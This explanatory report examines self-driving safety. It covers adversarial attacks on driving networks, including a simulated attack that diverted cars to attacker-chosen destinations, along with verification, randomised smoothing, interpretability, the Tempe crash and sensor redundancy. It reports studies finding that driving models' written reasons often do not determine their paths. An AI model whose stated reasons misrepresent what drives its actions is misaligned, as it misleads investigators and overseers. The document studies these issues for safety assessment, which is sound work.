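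### Attacks on complete driving systems

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks on four detectors as parts of a full driving system. According to a summary of that study in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), attacks that made detectors miss objects more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the car once tracking, planning and control were included.

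A complete system can still be vulnerable. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a simulated attack that diverted a car to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes.

End-to-end models have had less scrutiny. *AD²* (2026) finds that most earlier work tested single modules and very little examined end-to-end driving in which each output affects the next input. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four end-to-end planners on benchmark data. One lost at most 3.3% of its driving score to a patch meant to imitate a physical object, but digital changes degraded its performance substantially, so testing only the patch might have made the model seem robust.

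It is debatable how much robustness to deliberate attack matters for road safety, because an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove the sign. But a missing sign also endangers human drivers and somebody is likely to report it, while an altered sign may look harmless to people and affect every car that runs the same network. Attack tests are worthwhile even if real attacks stay rare, because the tests reveal errors that random testing would almost never find.

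### Adversarial training and its cost

The usual defence is adversarial training, which lowers the average of the *worst* loss within the limit ε around each training image, rather than the average loss on the images themselves. Every training step therefore includes a search for a damaging change, which makes training slower. Adversarial training also forces the network to give the same answer throughout the region around each image, which can make it harder to separate similar objects.

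Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for a closely related method, which trains against calculated bounds on the worst case. The network's task was to sort tiny photographs into ten classes. When engineers trained it to withstand changes of up to 2/255, it classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, and a verification program could prove that it was both correct and robust on 66.0%. Training the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255 lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 26 percentage points, to 57.2%, and the proven share to 35.5%.

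Driving networks may lose less accuracy, but the trade-off affects safety directly. Almost every pedestrian a robotaxi meets will be wearing ordinary clothes, so a detector that resists rare attacks but misses more of these pedestrians could lead to more injuries overall.

### Proving that no attack exists

A network that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a stronger attack. Formal verification removes this doubt for a defined set of inputs by proving that a property holds for all of them.

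Exact verification uses the structure of common networks, in which a neuron is "on" and passes on its input if that input is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a simple linear formula, and a program can check whether a forbidden output is possible. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, so the program must rule out most of them without checking each one. Given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

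Bound propagation is faster but less precise. It starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but a simple calculation that treats the copies as unrelated gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. If the property holds for the whole calculated range, this proves it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the violation may involve only values the network can't produce. Splitting the input range into 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.6 halves the error, and the best current tools combine bound propagation with repeated splitting.

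Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, became known for checking 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 cases involving these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per case.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 16 main benchmarks. The competition has also grown since then, to 24. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows its results on four benchmarks.

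| Task | Network | Input values | Cases | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Object detection | Cut-down version of the YOLOv2 detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Photograph classification | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

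The last row is further from the scale of a driving network than it looks. Some of its 18 cases allowed only a single pixel to change. An image from nuScenes, a common set of driving recordings, has 1,600 by 900 pixels with three colour values each, according to *PhysPatch* (2025). That is 4.3 million values from one camera, 29 times as many as in the last row and more than 500 times as many as in the object detection benchmark. *LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detectors.

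Most of the image proofs also cover only a single photograph and slight variations of it. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 new images an hour, and a proof about a test photograph applies only to any that happen to be almost identical to it.

#### Checking the proofs

Verification programs also have faults. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 cases on one benchmark, while the winner reported only 123. ACT may have been right, but a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes design and coding errors in earlier robustness certifiers.

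Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. On a benchmark of 50 cases for adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 and the runner-up found counterexamples in 17. That makes 51, so at least one case was both proved and refuted. The overlap is probably due to the rules, which tolerated counterexamples that missed the required output by up to 0.0001. An approval authority would need proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

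### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks because it needs only their outputs. A program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and p is the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy.

Moving the image by a distance r can lower p, but never below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), this bound stays above one half, so the winning answer cannot change. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) derives the same radius from a slightly stronger formula that also uses the probability of the second most common answer.

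With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.
2. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is 388.
3. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by 0.58/388, or 0.0015.
4. On the usual scale of 255, that is about 0.4 of one brightness step.

To obtain this guarantee, the network has to recognise images in which noise typically shifts each colour value by 64 steps. If an attacker changes only a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the guarantee covers a shift of only about 9 steps in every value there, but a sticker usually changes the colours much more.

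The program must also estimate p from samples. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard method, which calculates a lower limit for p at a chosen confidence. To establish that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, the network must give the same answer on 688 noisy copies of one image. A car that checked ten frames a second would have to run the network almost 7,000 times a second. Doubling the radius without increasing the noise would take about 4 million identical answers per image. More noise also enlarges the radius but reduces accuracy, as experiments in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) showed. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that describe this trade-off as inherent in the method.

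A correct proof by bound propagation is certain, while a smoothing certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong and applies to the majority vote instead of a single run of the network. *LipSSD* describes median smoothing, a variant that extends the method to the boxes and classes that a detector produces.

### Fog and unfamiliar vehicles

Suppose fog shifts every brightness value in the image by 50 steps. The total change is about 130 times the radius calculated above, so the certificate doesn't apply. The network might still recognise a pedestrian in the fog, but only a test with fog could show whether it does.

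An unfamiliar vehicle is a different problem because it is not a slightly altered version of anything in the test data. A program can calculate a certificate for its image, but the certificate guarantees only that the network's answer will stay the same when the image changes slightly. That answer may be wrong, for example if the network has labelled an overturned lorry as empty road.

Some researchers have tried to prove that networks behave correctly under more realistic changes, which they describe with a few numbers. One competition benchmark uses a second network to draw a vehicle ahead at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings. The tools check whether the tested network's distance estimate always stays close to the chosen distance. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. Such a proof covers only images that the second network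 can draw, and real streets contain others. Another benchmark moves or turns the camera. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6, but the movement given as an example is a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Properties that engineers can write down

Proof works best on small components whose inputs have a physical meaning. For example, a network might set a car's acceleration from the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both. Engineers can require that it never accelerate when the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, and a verification program can check every combination of gap and speeds in the ODD, including those that no test drive has produced. If the property fails, the program gives the exact gap and speeds at which it fails, so engineers can correct the network and check again. The 16 or 17 counterexamples in the cruise control benchmark are useful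 for this reason.

To state the requirement "detect every pedestrian" formally, somebody would need a rule that decides, for any grid of 4.3 million numbers, whether it shows a pedestrian. Such a rule would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, making the network unnecessary. Robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled and requiring only that small changes to it do not change the network's answer. Even thousands of these proofs would not show that the photographs are representative of the people the car will meet.

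This objection rules out a complete proof of perception, but not proofs about what the car does with perception's output. In a modular car, engineers can try to prove that the planner brakes whenever the object list contains a person in the car's path, and use tests to estimate how often the list omits someone. A pure end-to-end system has no object list, so the braking rule would have to refer to pedestrians in the raw image, where no one can define them.

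## Finding out why a network decided as it did, and whether certification needs to know

Engineers cannot fully prove that a perception network is correct, but they can examine how it reaches its answers and judge whether it does so for good reasons. Opacity, one of the four gaps DENSO identified, makes this difficult. People want "transparency" in automated driving for different purposes, and an explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another.

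### Who needs an explanation, and what it should contain

If a robotaxi brakes late for a woman with a pushchair, the engineer fixing the fault needs a cause they can change, such as too few pushchairs in the training images. A rough guess is enough, because they can add more of these images, retrain the network and check whether the fault disappears.

A safety assessor has to judge how the car will behave on streets where nobody has tested it, so the explanation must be general. For example, the explanation might be that the network recognises people by the outline of their head and shoulders, whatever they are pushing. The assessor would also need evidence for this claim and a description of the conditions in which it is false.

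A crash investigator needs an accurate account of what the system detected in one crash and when, what it predicted, what it did, and which change would have prevented the collision. The public needs a plain account of what went wrong, who was responsible and whether the company has fixed the problem. This second account can leave out the network's internals, but it has to be true, and outsiders cannot check it.

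An explanation method that is good enough for debugging may not be good enough for approval, because a wrong explanation that wastes a few days of an engineer's time could also lead an assessor to approve a dangerous car.

### Heat maps and local approximations

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for "pedestrian" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the score were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, it would change by 3 per unit of x₁ and 0.5 per unit of x₂, so the first pixel would appear six times as strong on the map. Other versions, such as Grad-CAM, do a similar calculation on a late layer of the network and stretch the result over the image.

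LIME, a method from 2016, works without access to the network's internals. It divides the image into patches, hides random combinations of them, runs the network on each altered image and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate how much each patch contributes to the network's score.

The weighted sum can be misleading. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 if the woman's head, her legs or both are visible, and 0.1 if neither is. If LIME gives equal weight to the four possible combinations, it assigns 0.4 to the head and 0.4 to the legs. An engineer would conclude that hiding the legs lowers the score by 0.4, but hiding only the legs in the original image would leave the score at 0.9. Hiding patches also creates images unlike anything on the road, so the method may partly measure how the network reacts to grey squares.

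A more basic problem with heat maps is that some may not reflect what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's parameters with random values, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the heat maps from before and after. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change. A second test trains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, turned out to be independent of both the parameters and the training data.

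Such maps can still look convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the 2018 work's point that a program that only traces edges produces a coherent picture unrelated to the network's decision. A map that neatly outlines the woman and her pushchair might therefore reassure an assessor even if they had no effect on the network's decision.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticized the tests, finding that their results depend on the task and the images. On tasks designed so that the relevant object was known, guided backpropagation and the plain method both passed. A heat map that fails the original test may therefore be more accurate than the result suggests, but nobody has a set of correct maps to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name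 them, which is closer to what a car needs.

Even a valid heat map shows only which part of the image influenced the decision. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) object that such a map does not show what the model has learned to represent, and that it highlights only the most prominent of the many factors in a driving decision. If the map is bright over a pushchair, for example, the network may have treated the pushchair as part of a person or as a shopping trolley, and the map does not show which.

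### Concepts and internal features

Concept-based methods try to explain why a network decided as it did. In TCAV, the best known of these methods, an engineer collects a set of images that share a concept, such as "person pushing something", and a set of random images. A program finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for "pedestrian". TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

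Engineers can use sparse autoencoders to search for concepts without listing them in advance. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the driving model's internal activity, perhaps 256 numbers, as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each nonzero entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing. Engineers name a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most strongly.

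Motzkus and Bernhard then check whether the features affect the driving. They first estimate each feature's influence by multiplying its difference from its average by the output's sensitivity to it. If a feature has a value of 0.8 against an average of 0.3, and the collision score rises by 2 for each unit the feature increases, the estimated effect is 1.0. For the most influential features, they reset the value to its average, run the model again and measure the actual effect. By suppressing features linked to errors, they improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights without retraining the model, a result that an engineer looking for faults could use immediately.

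Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues applied the technique to a small, single-camera end-to-end planner in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). The features fell into four groups, which matched the car's intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy. This match is unsurprising, because the intended route was one of the planner's inputs. When the researchers combined 9,000 images with different routes and past movements, the image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. About two thirds of the variation came from the route and the car's own movement.

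The team's image edits are better evidence. Adding a stop sign or changing a traffic light, with everything else held constant, systematically shifted particular features. Strengthening a single feature proportionally increased the curving or braking in the planned path. These experiments show that some features have a visual cause and affect the driving, but they can't show that the list of features is complete, and an assessor would also need to know about any that were missed.

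### Driving models that give reasons in words

Some recent end-to-end models produce a written reason along with a trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a model that first writes a short "chain of causation", such as slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, and then generates a trajectory. The company reports that further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, improved the consistency between reasons and actions by 37%.

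An investigator or passenger could read such a sentence without any training. But the sentence explains the trajectory only if the trajectory depends on it, and the design doesn't guarantee that. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of Alpamayo that generates the trajectory reads the language model's stored internal state at every layer. That state covers the camera images, the car's recent movement and the instructions as well as the sentence, so the trajectory can depend on the images without depending on the sentence.

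*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested the link between driving models' written reasoning and their plans by training models with and without particular inputs. Removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing data on the car's own movement and its navigation instructions reduced them sharply. The researchers suggested that the reasoning was a by-product of training and did not cause the plan.

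Those comparisons were between differently trained models. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reason inside a finished model and kept the scene the same. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", or deleted the sentence. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, to allow for sensitivity to wording. They also blanked the cameras to see how far the path moved without a view of the road. The table gives the average shift in the path for three models on the same set of real driving scenes. The last column covers unedited outputs containing a stated move to the left or right.

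| Model | Wrong decision inserted | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the announced side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually matched its words, including in 187 of 202 scenes from a second data set. Yet deleting the reason changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. The words and the path may agree because both follow the model's driving instruction. If so, the words describe the manoeuvre correctly but did not cause it.

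Alpamayo-1.5 has the opposite pattern. Its path responded most to a false reason but ended on the announced side less than half the time. Part of this may be because the comparison used only the end of the path, and a car that nudges right around a parked truck on a road that bends left will finish to the left of where it started. Even so, the paths that went with "left" and "right" finished a median of 1 cm apart, so an investigator could not infer from the sentence where the car was heading.

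Manalu and colleagues treat a weak response to edited reasons as a failing. It does make the model harder to explain, but it may also make the car safer, because the car should still stop for a pedestrian in its camera image when its text wrongly describes the road as clear. A model that always acted on its text would be more dangerous whenever the text was wrong.

The team also removed objects from the images, such as a truck given in the model's text as the reason for moving over. The new text consistently no longer mentioned the removed object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described.

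### Training models to be consistent

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. The study compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

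They then trained a planner to produce consistent reasoning. A second model checked five links, including whether the description fitted the scene and whether the path fitted the stated justification. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only to match human paths. The planner trained for consistency had an average path error about 4% larger. Gemini, another AI model, did the scoring. It had agreed with the majority of human judges on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

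The planner did much worse when the team inserted hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. It recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of them, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, which the team describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to yield to a cyclist, but it steered without slowing down. The hazards were artificial images of a type absent from all the models' training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a real car would fail. But they suggest that stated reasons are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where an assessor most needs them.

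Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. The text is best treated as another model output. An engineer can use it as a lead, but an investigator who finds "yielding to cyclist" in a log should not accept that as the cause of what the car did.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph. Uber relied on a test operator to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash.

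The car had a modular system, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used its records to reconstruct what happened.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
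| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software kept changing her label, which disrupted the prediction of her path. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without a history, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label then lasted long enough, the software gave her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the lane rather than cross the road.

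At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved more than 4 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, between the first detection and 2.5 seconds before impact. A program that stored her positions could have calculated that she was crossing. Uber's software could predict such a path for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but only from the movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

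The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases, to avoid stopping hard for false alarms. After that second, the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. According to Uber, this version would have identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the software included several changes, the test doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

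The NTSB's investigators reported how the network labelled a woman with a bicycle, but did not establish why it took her for a vehicle. They did not need to, because they could trace the failure to design decisions, such as discarding the history, and to Uber's poor oversight of its operators. An engineer trying to repair the classifier would have needed to know why it mislabelled her. The investigation also depended on Uber's cooperation, since the company supplied the data and the playback.

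### What an end-to-end system would leave to examine

If the Tempe car had used a pure end-to-end model, the table would have no middle or right-hand column. Investigators would have the sensor recordings, the car's speed and the planned trajectories. They could see that the trajectories kept passing through the space the woman was about to enter, but they could not tell from these records whether the model had failed to detect her, misjudged her movement or given her too little weight when planning.

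They could still replay the recording through the exact version of the model and edit the scene, for example by removing the bicycle, moving the woman to a crosswalk or adding daylight. If the model braked once the bicycle was gone, the bicycle would be part of the cause, even though no label had ever existed. But a replay is informative only if the unedited recording first reproduces the original decision. Alpamayo's trajectory generator starts from random noise, so replaying the same scene can produce a different path unless the car recorded the noise or the number used to generate it.

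Engineers could also save some of the model's internal activity. In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, the relevant state is 384 numbers after each of four stages. Storing these ten times a second, at four bytes each, would take less than 4 megabytes a minute. The internal state of a large language-based model is far larger. In either case, investigators would still have to interpret the numbers. If the design keeps an object list, they could read part of the explanation directly, although the planner may not have relied on that list.

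Regulators have begun to discuss these problems. In October 2026, Japan presented an approach to end-to-end systems to the UN working group on automated driving. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the paper lists two advantages of such systems, flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on expensive detailed maps. It also lists three concerns: it is hard to see how the systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find root causes after an accident. Japan proposes that the group identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then consider amending the rules. The proposal does not yet contain any such requirements.

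The three concerns differ in how hard they are to solve. Companies can largely solve reproducibility by keeping every software version, the raw inputs and the random numbers. Engineers can then use replays and edited recordings to narrow down the root cause of a particular crash. Visibility into decisions in general depends on the explanation methods described above, none of which is yet reliable enough for a regulator to prescribe.

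Later the same month, the Netherlands suggested a different approach in another UN group. It would regulate how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars in use, without setting test procedures for particular AI products. An auditor could apply this to any kind of model. However, a company with good processes may still produce a network that nobody can explain, so the Dutch proposal does not resolve Japan's first concern.

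### Whether opacity blocks certification

One side in the dispute over certification argues that regulators can judge a driving system by its behaviour, as driving examiners already judge people without inspecting their brains. Psychologists can't read decisions directly from the brain, but they have learned a great deal about memory by varying what people have to remember and recording their mistakes. Testers could similarly show a car pedestrians who are 25%, 50% or 75% hidden and measure when it brakes. They would use the results to model what the system can do, then predict its behaviour in new situations and test those predictions. After that, the software would run in trials without controlling the car, and later drive under supervision.

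This is a stronger proposal than counting miles. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and its software still mishandled people crossing away from crosswalks. A designed experiment would probably have exposed the fault. After the crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the scene with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle to test the standard Volvo's emergency brake, which Uber had disabled while its system was driving. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

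The comparison with a driving test is weaker. An examiner can assume that a person who stops for a woman with a pushchair will also stop for a man with a shopping trolley, because people recognise other people in much the same way. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker shows that this assumption does not hold for networks. Testers would also have to repeat the experiments after every software update.

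The opposing view is that tests can never cover an open world, so an assessor needs a reason to believe that good results will extend to untested situations. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), by a German research network with companies including Bosch and Volkswagen, describes fundamental barriers that currently block certification. It calls for guarantees that a system will behave as specified in all circumstances, including new ones, or at least that deviations will be rare enough for society to accept.

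The word "block" is too strong. Waymo already operates without human drivers, using networks that nobody can fully explain. SafeTRANS wrote the roadmap to win support for a research centre, which gave it an interest in presenting the problem as unsolved. It cited the car industry's retreat from highly automated driving as a consequence of the problem. The roadmap's weaker demand, that deviations be rare, is also statistical, so testers can support it with enough representative driving, without understanding the network.

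Still, SafeTRANS is right about what statistics leave out, because even a very low failure rate is no evidence of how the network will handle a kind of encounter that was absent from the sample. An accurate account of how the network recognises people could fill this gap, but existing methods don't provide one. For example, AutoVLA's sentences usually matched the path, so an assessor who relied on them might have wrongly concluded that a different reason would produce a different path.

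The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the best evidence for any explanation is behavioural. Gagvani and colleagues showed that their features mattered by changing them and observing the effect on the planned path, and Manalu and colleagues used the same method to identify weak explanations. An assessor could therefore accept an explanation as evidence if it predicts behaviour that the company has not yet tested.

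Suppose a company claims that its detector recognises wheelchair users by their head and shoulders. An assessor can test this by choosing 100 new scenes, some with the wheels hidden and some with the shoulders hidden, and asking the company to predict which people the detector will miss. If the company gets 95 right, and somebody who knows only the detector's average score gets 70 right, the assessor has some reason to trust the explanation. If the company does no better than that person, the assessor should ignore the explanation, even if the heat map looks persuasive.

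An assessor can certify a system without a complete account of the network's reasoning if the company has tested representative driving, run experiments of this kind and kept records that let investigators replay a failure. Opacity should still count against the system, because without a tested explanation, the evidence applies only to conditions close to those in the tests, and the assessor should limit approval to those conditions. Even a successful prediction about wheelchair users would not show how the detector will respond to an object that nobody thought to include.

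## Designing the vehicle to withstand the network's errors

No test, proof or explanation can yet show that a perception network will detect every pedestrian, so engineers design the rest of the car assuming that the network will sometimes be wrong. A second sensor may detect someone the camera missed, a plausibility check may reject an impossible output, a fixed rule may forbid a dangerous manoeuvre, and a fallback may stop the car when its information is unreliable. These measures can make the car much safer than any one of its networks, provided that they don't fail when the network does.

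### What a second channel is worth

Suppose a robotaxi has two perception channels, one using cameras and the other using lidar and radar, and brakes if either detects a pedestrian. Each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss a given pedestrian with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as a parked van that hides most of the person from both sensors. Out of a million pedestrians, each channel misses 1,000. Both channels miss the same 50 people because of the common cause and about one more by chance, so the car misses about 51 people. The second channel still eliminates 95% of the misses, but the car misses 51 times as many people as in the first calculation.

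*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the general formula for how often two channels miss the same object. If each channel misses a share p of objects, the share missed by both is approximately p² plus p times the correlation between their errors. The second term dominates unless the correlation is about as small as p.

Arguments for redundancy often leave out common-cause failures. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that two independent channels, each only as good as a human driver, would fail together 50,000 times less often than a human driver fails. If 5% of each channel's failures had a cause that also made the other channel fail, the factor would be only 20.

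*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proposes three sensing subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It allows for some dependence between them by assuming that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would. On this assumption, about 100,000 hours of test data could support a target of one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. But c is unlikely to stay fixed as the sensors improve. If 5% of each subsystem's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, c is 51 when each fails once in 1,000 cases, and about 5,000 when each fails once in 100,000.

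A company could try to measure the dependence between the channels' errors, but then testing the channels separately no longer reduces the amount of data needed. Showing that each channel misses no more than one object in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test objects without a miss. According to Gottschalk and colleagues' analysis, showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing both channels together, or roughly 3 million objects in this example.

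### Whether networks and sensors fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and tiny photographs, and found that the errors within each pair had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.74. Training the two networks on separate images helped most, reducing the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. With a correlation of 0.58, the second channel in the robotaxi example would eliminate only 42% of the misses. But these networks were wrong on 9% to 34% of images, so the figures may not apply to a good pedestrian detector.

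Architecture mattered more in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) than in Gottschalk's work, probably because Gottschalk's two designs differed by only one layer. Nagao and Machida ran seven detectors on images from the CARLA simulator. Counting missed objects and false detections, two versions of the YOLO detector were wrong together in about 16% of cases. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were wrong together in about 7%.

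No voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses. A system that accepts whatever any one detector reports also accepts its false alarms, while one that requires agreement ignores people whom only one detector found. In the simulator, five detectors that all had to agree scored 0.410 on a standard measure of accuracy, while a single YOLO detector scored 0.522.

The best evidence on real sensors comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same 187,544 objects in the nuScenes driving recordings. The table shows each sensor's misses, derived from their results. The last column is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both sensors would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

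| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

These rates overstate how often a car would be unaware of an object, because they also count objects that the detector found but placed too inaccurately. But at every distance, the sensors failed together more often than independent sensors would. Within 10 m the correlation was about 0.16, three times the 0.05 in the robotaxi example. The second sensor was still useful, especially for small objects, since 13.7% of pedestrians were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

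A single network that combines camera and lidar data does not provide two independent channels. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that removing the lidar data from two such networks cut their detection scores by 89% and 95%, while removing the camera images did much less damage. The networks had learned to depend on lidar, so the camera images could not replace it.

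Two working sensors can also disagree because of a timing or calibration error. If the camera's clock runs late, the same cyclist appears in two places. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) include such errors in their classification of sensor faults in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They add that networks designed to tolerate a degraded sensor don't necessarily identify which one is faulty, so the car may keep driving without detecting that it has lost its redundancy.

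### A safe distance, if the car knows what is ahead

Engineers can also limit what the car does with its information. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is a set of rules for keeping safe distances and responding when they become too short. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

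or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards
- b_max, the hardest braking that it expects from the front car

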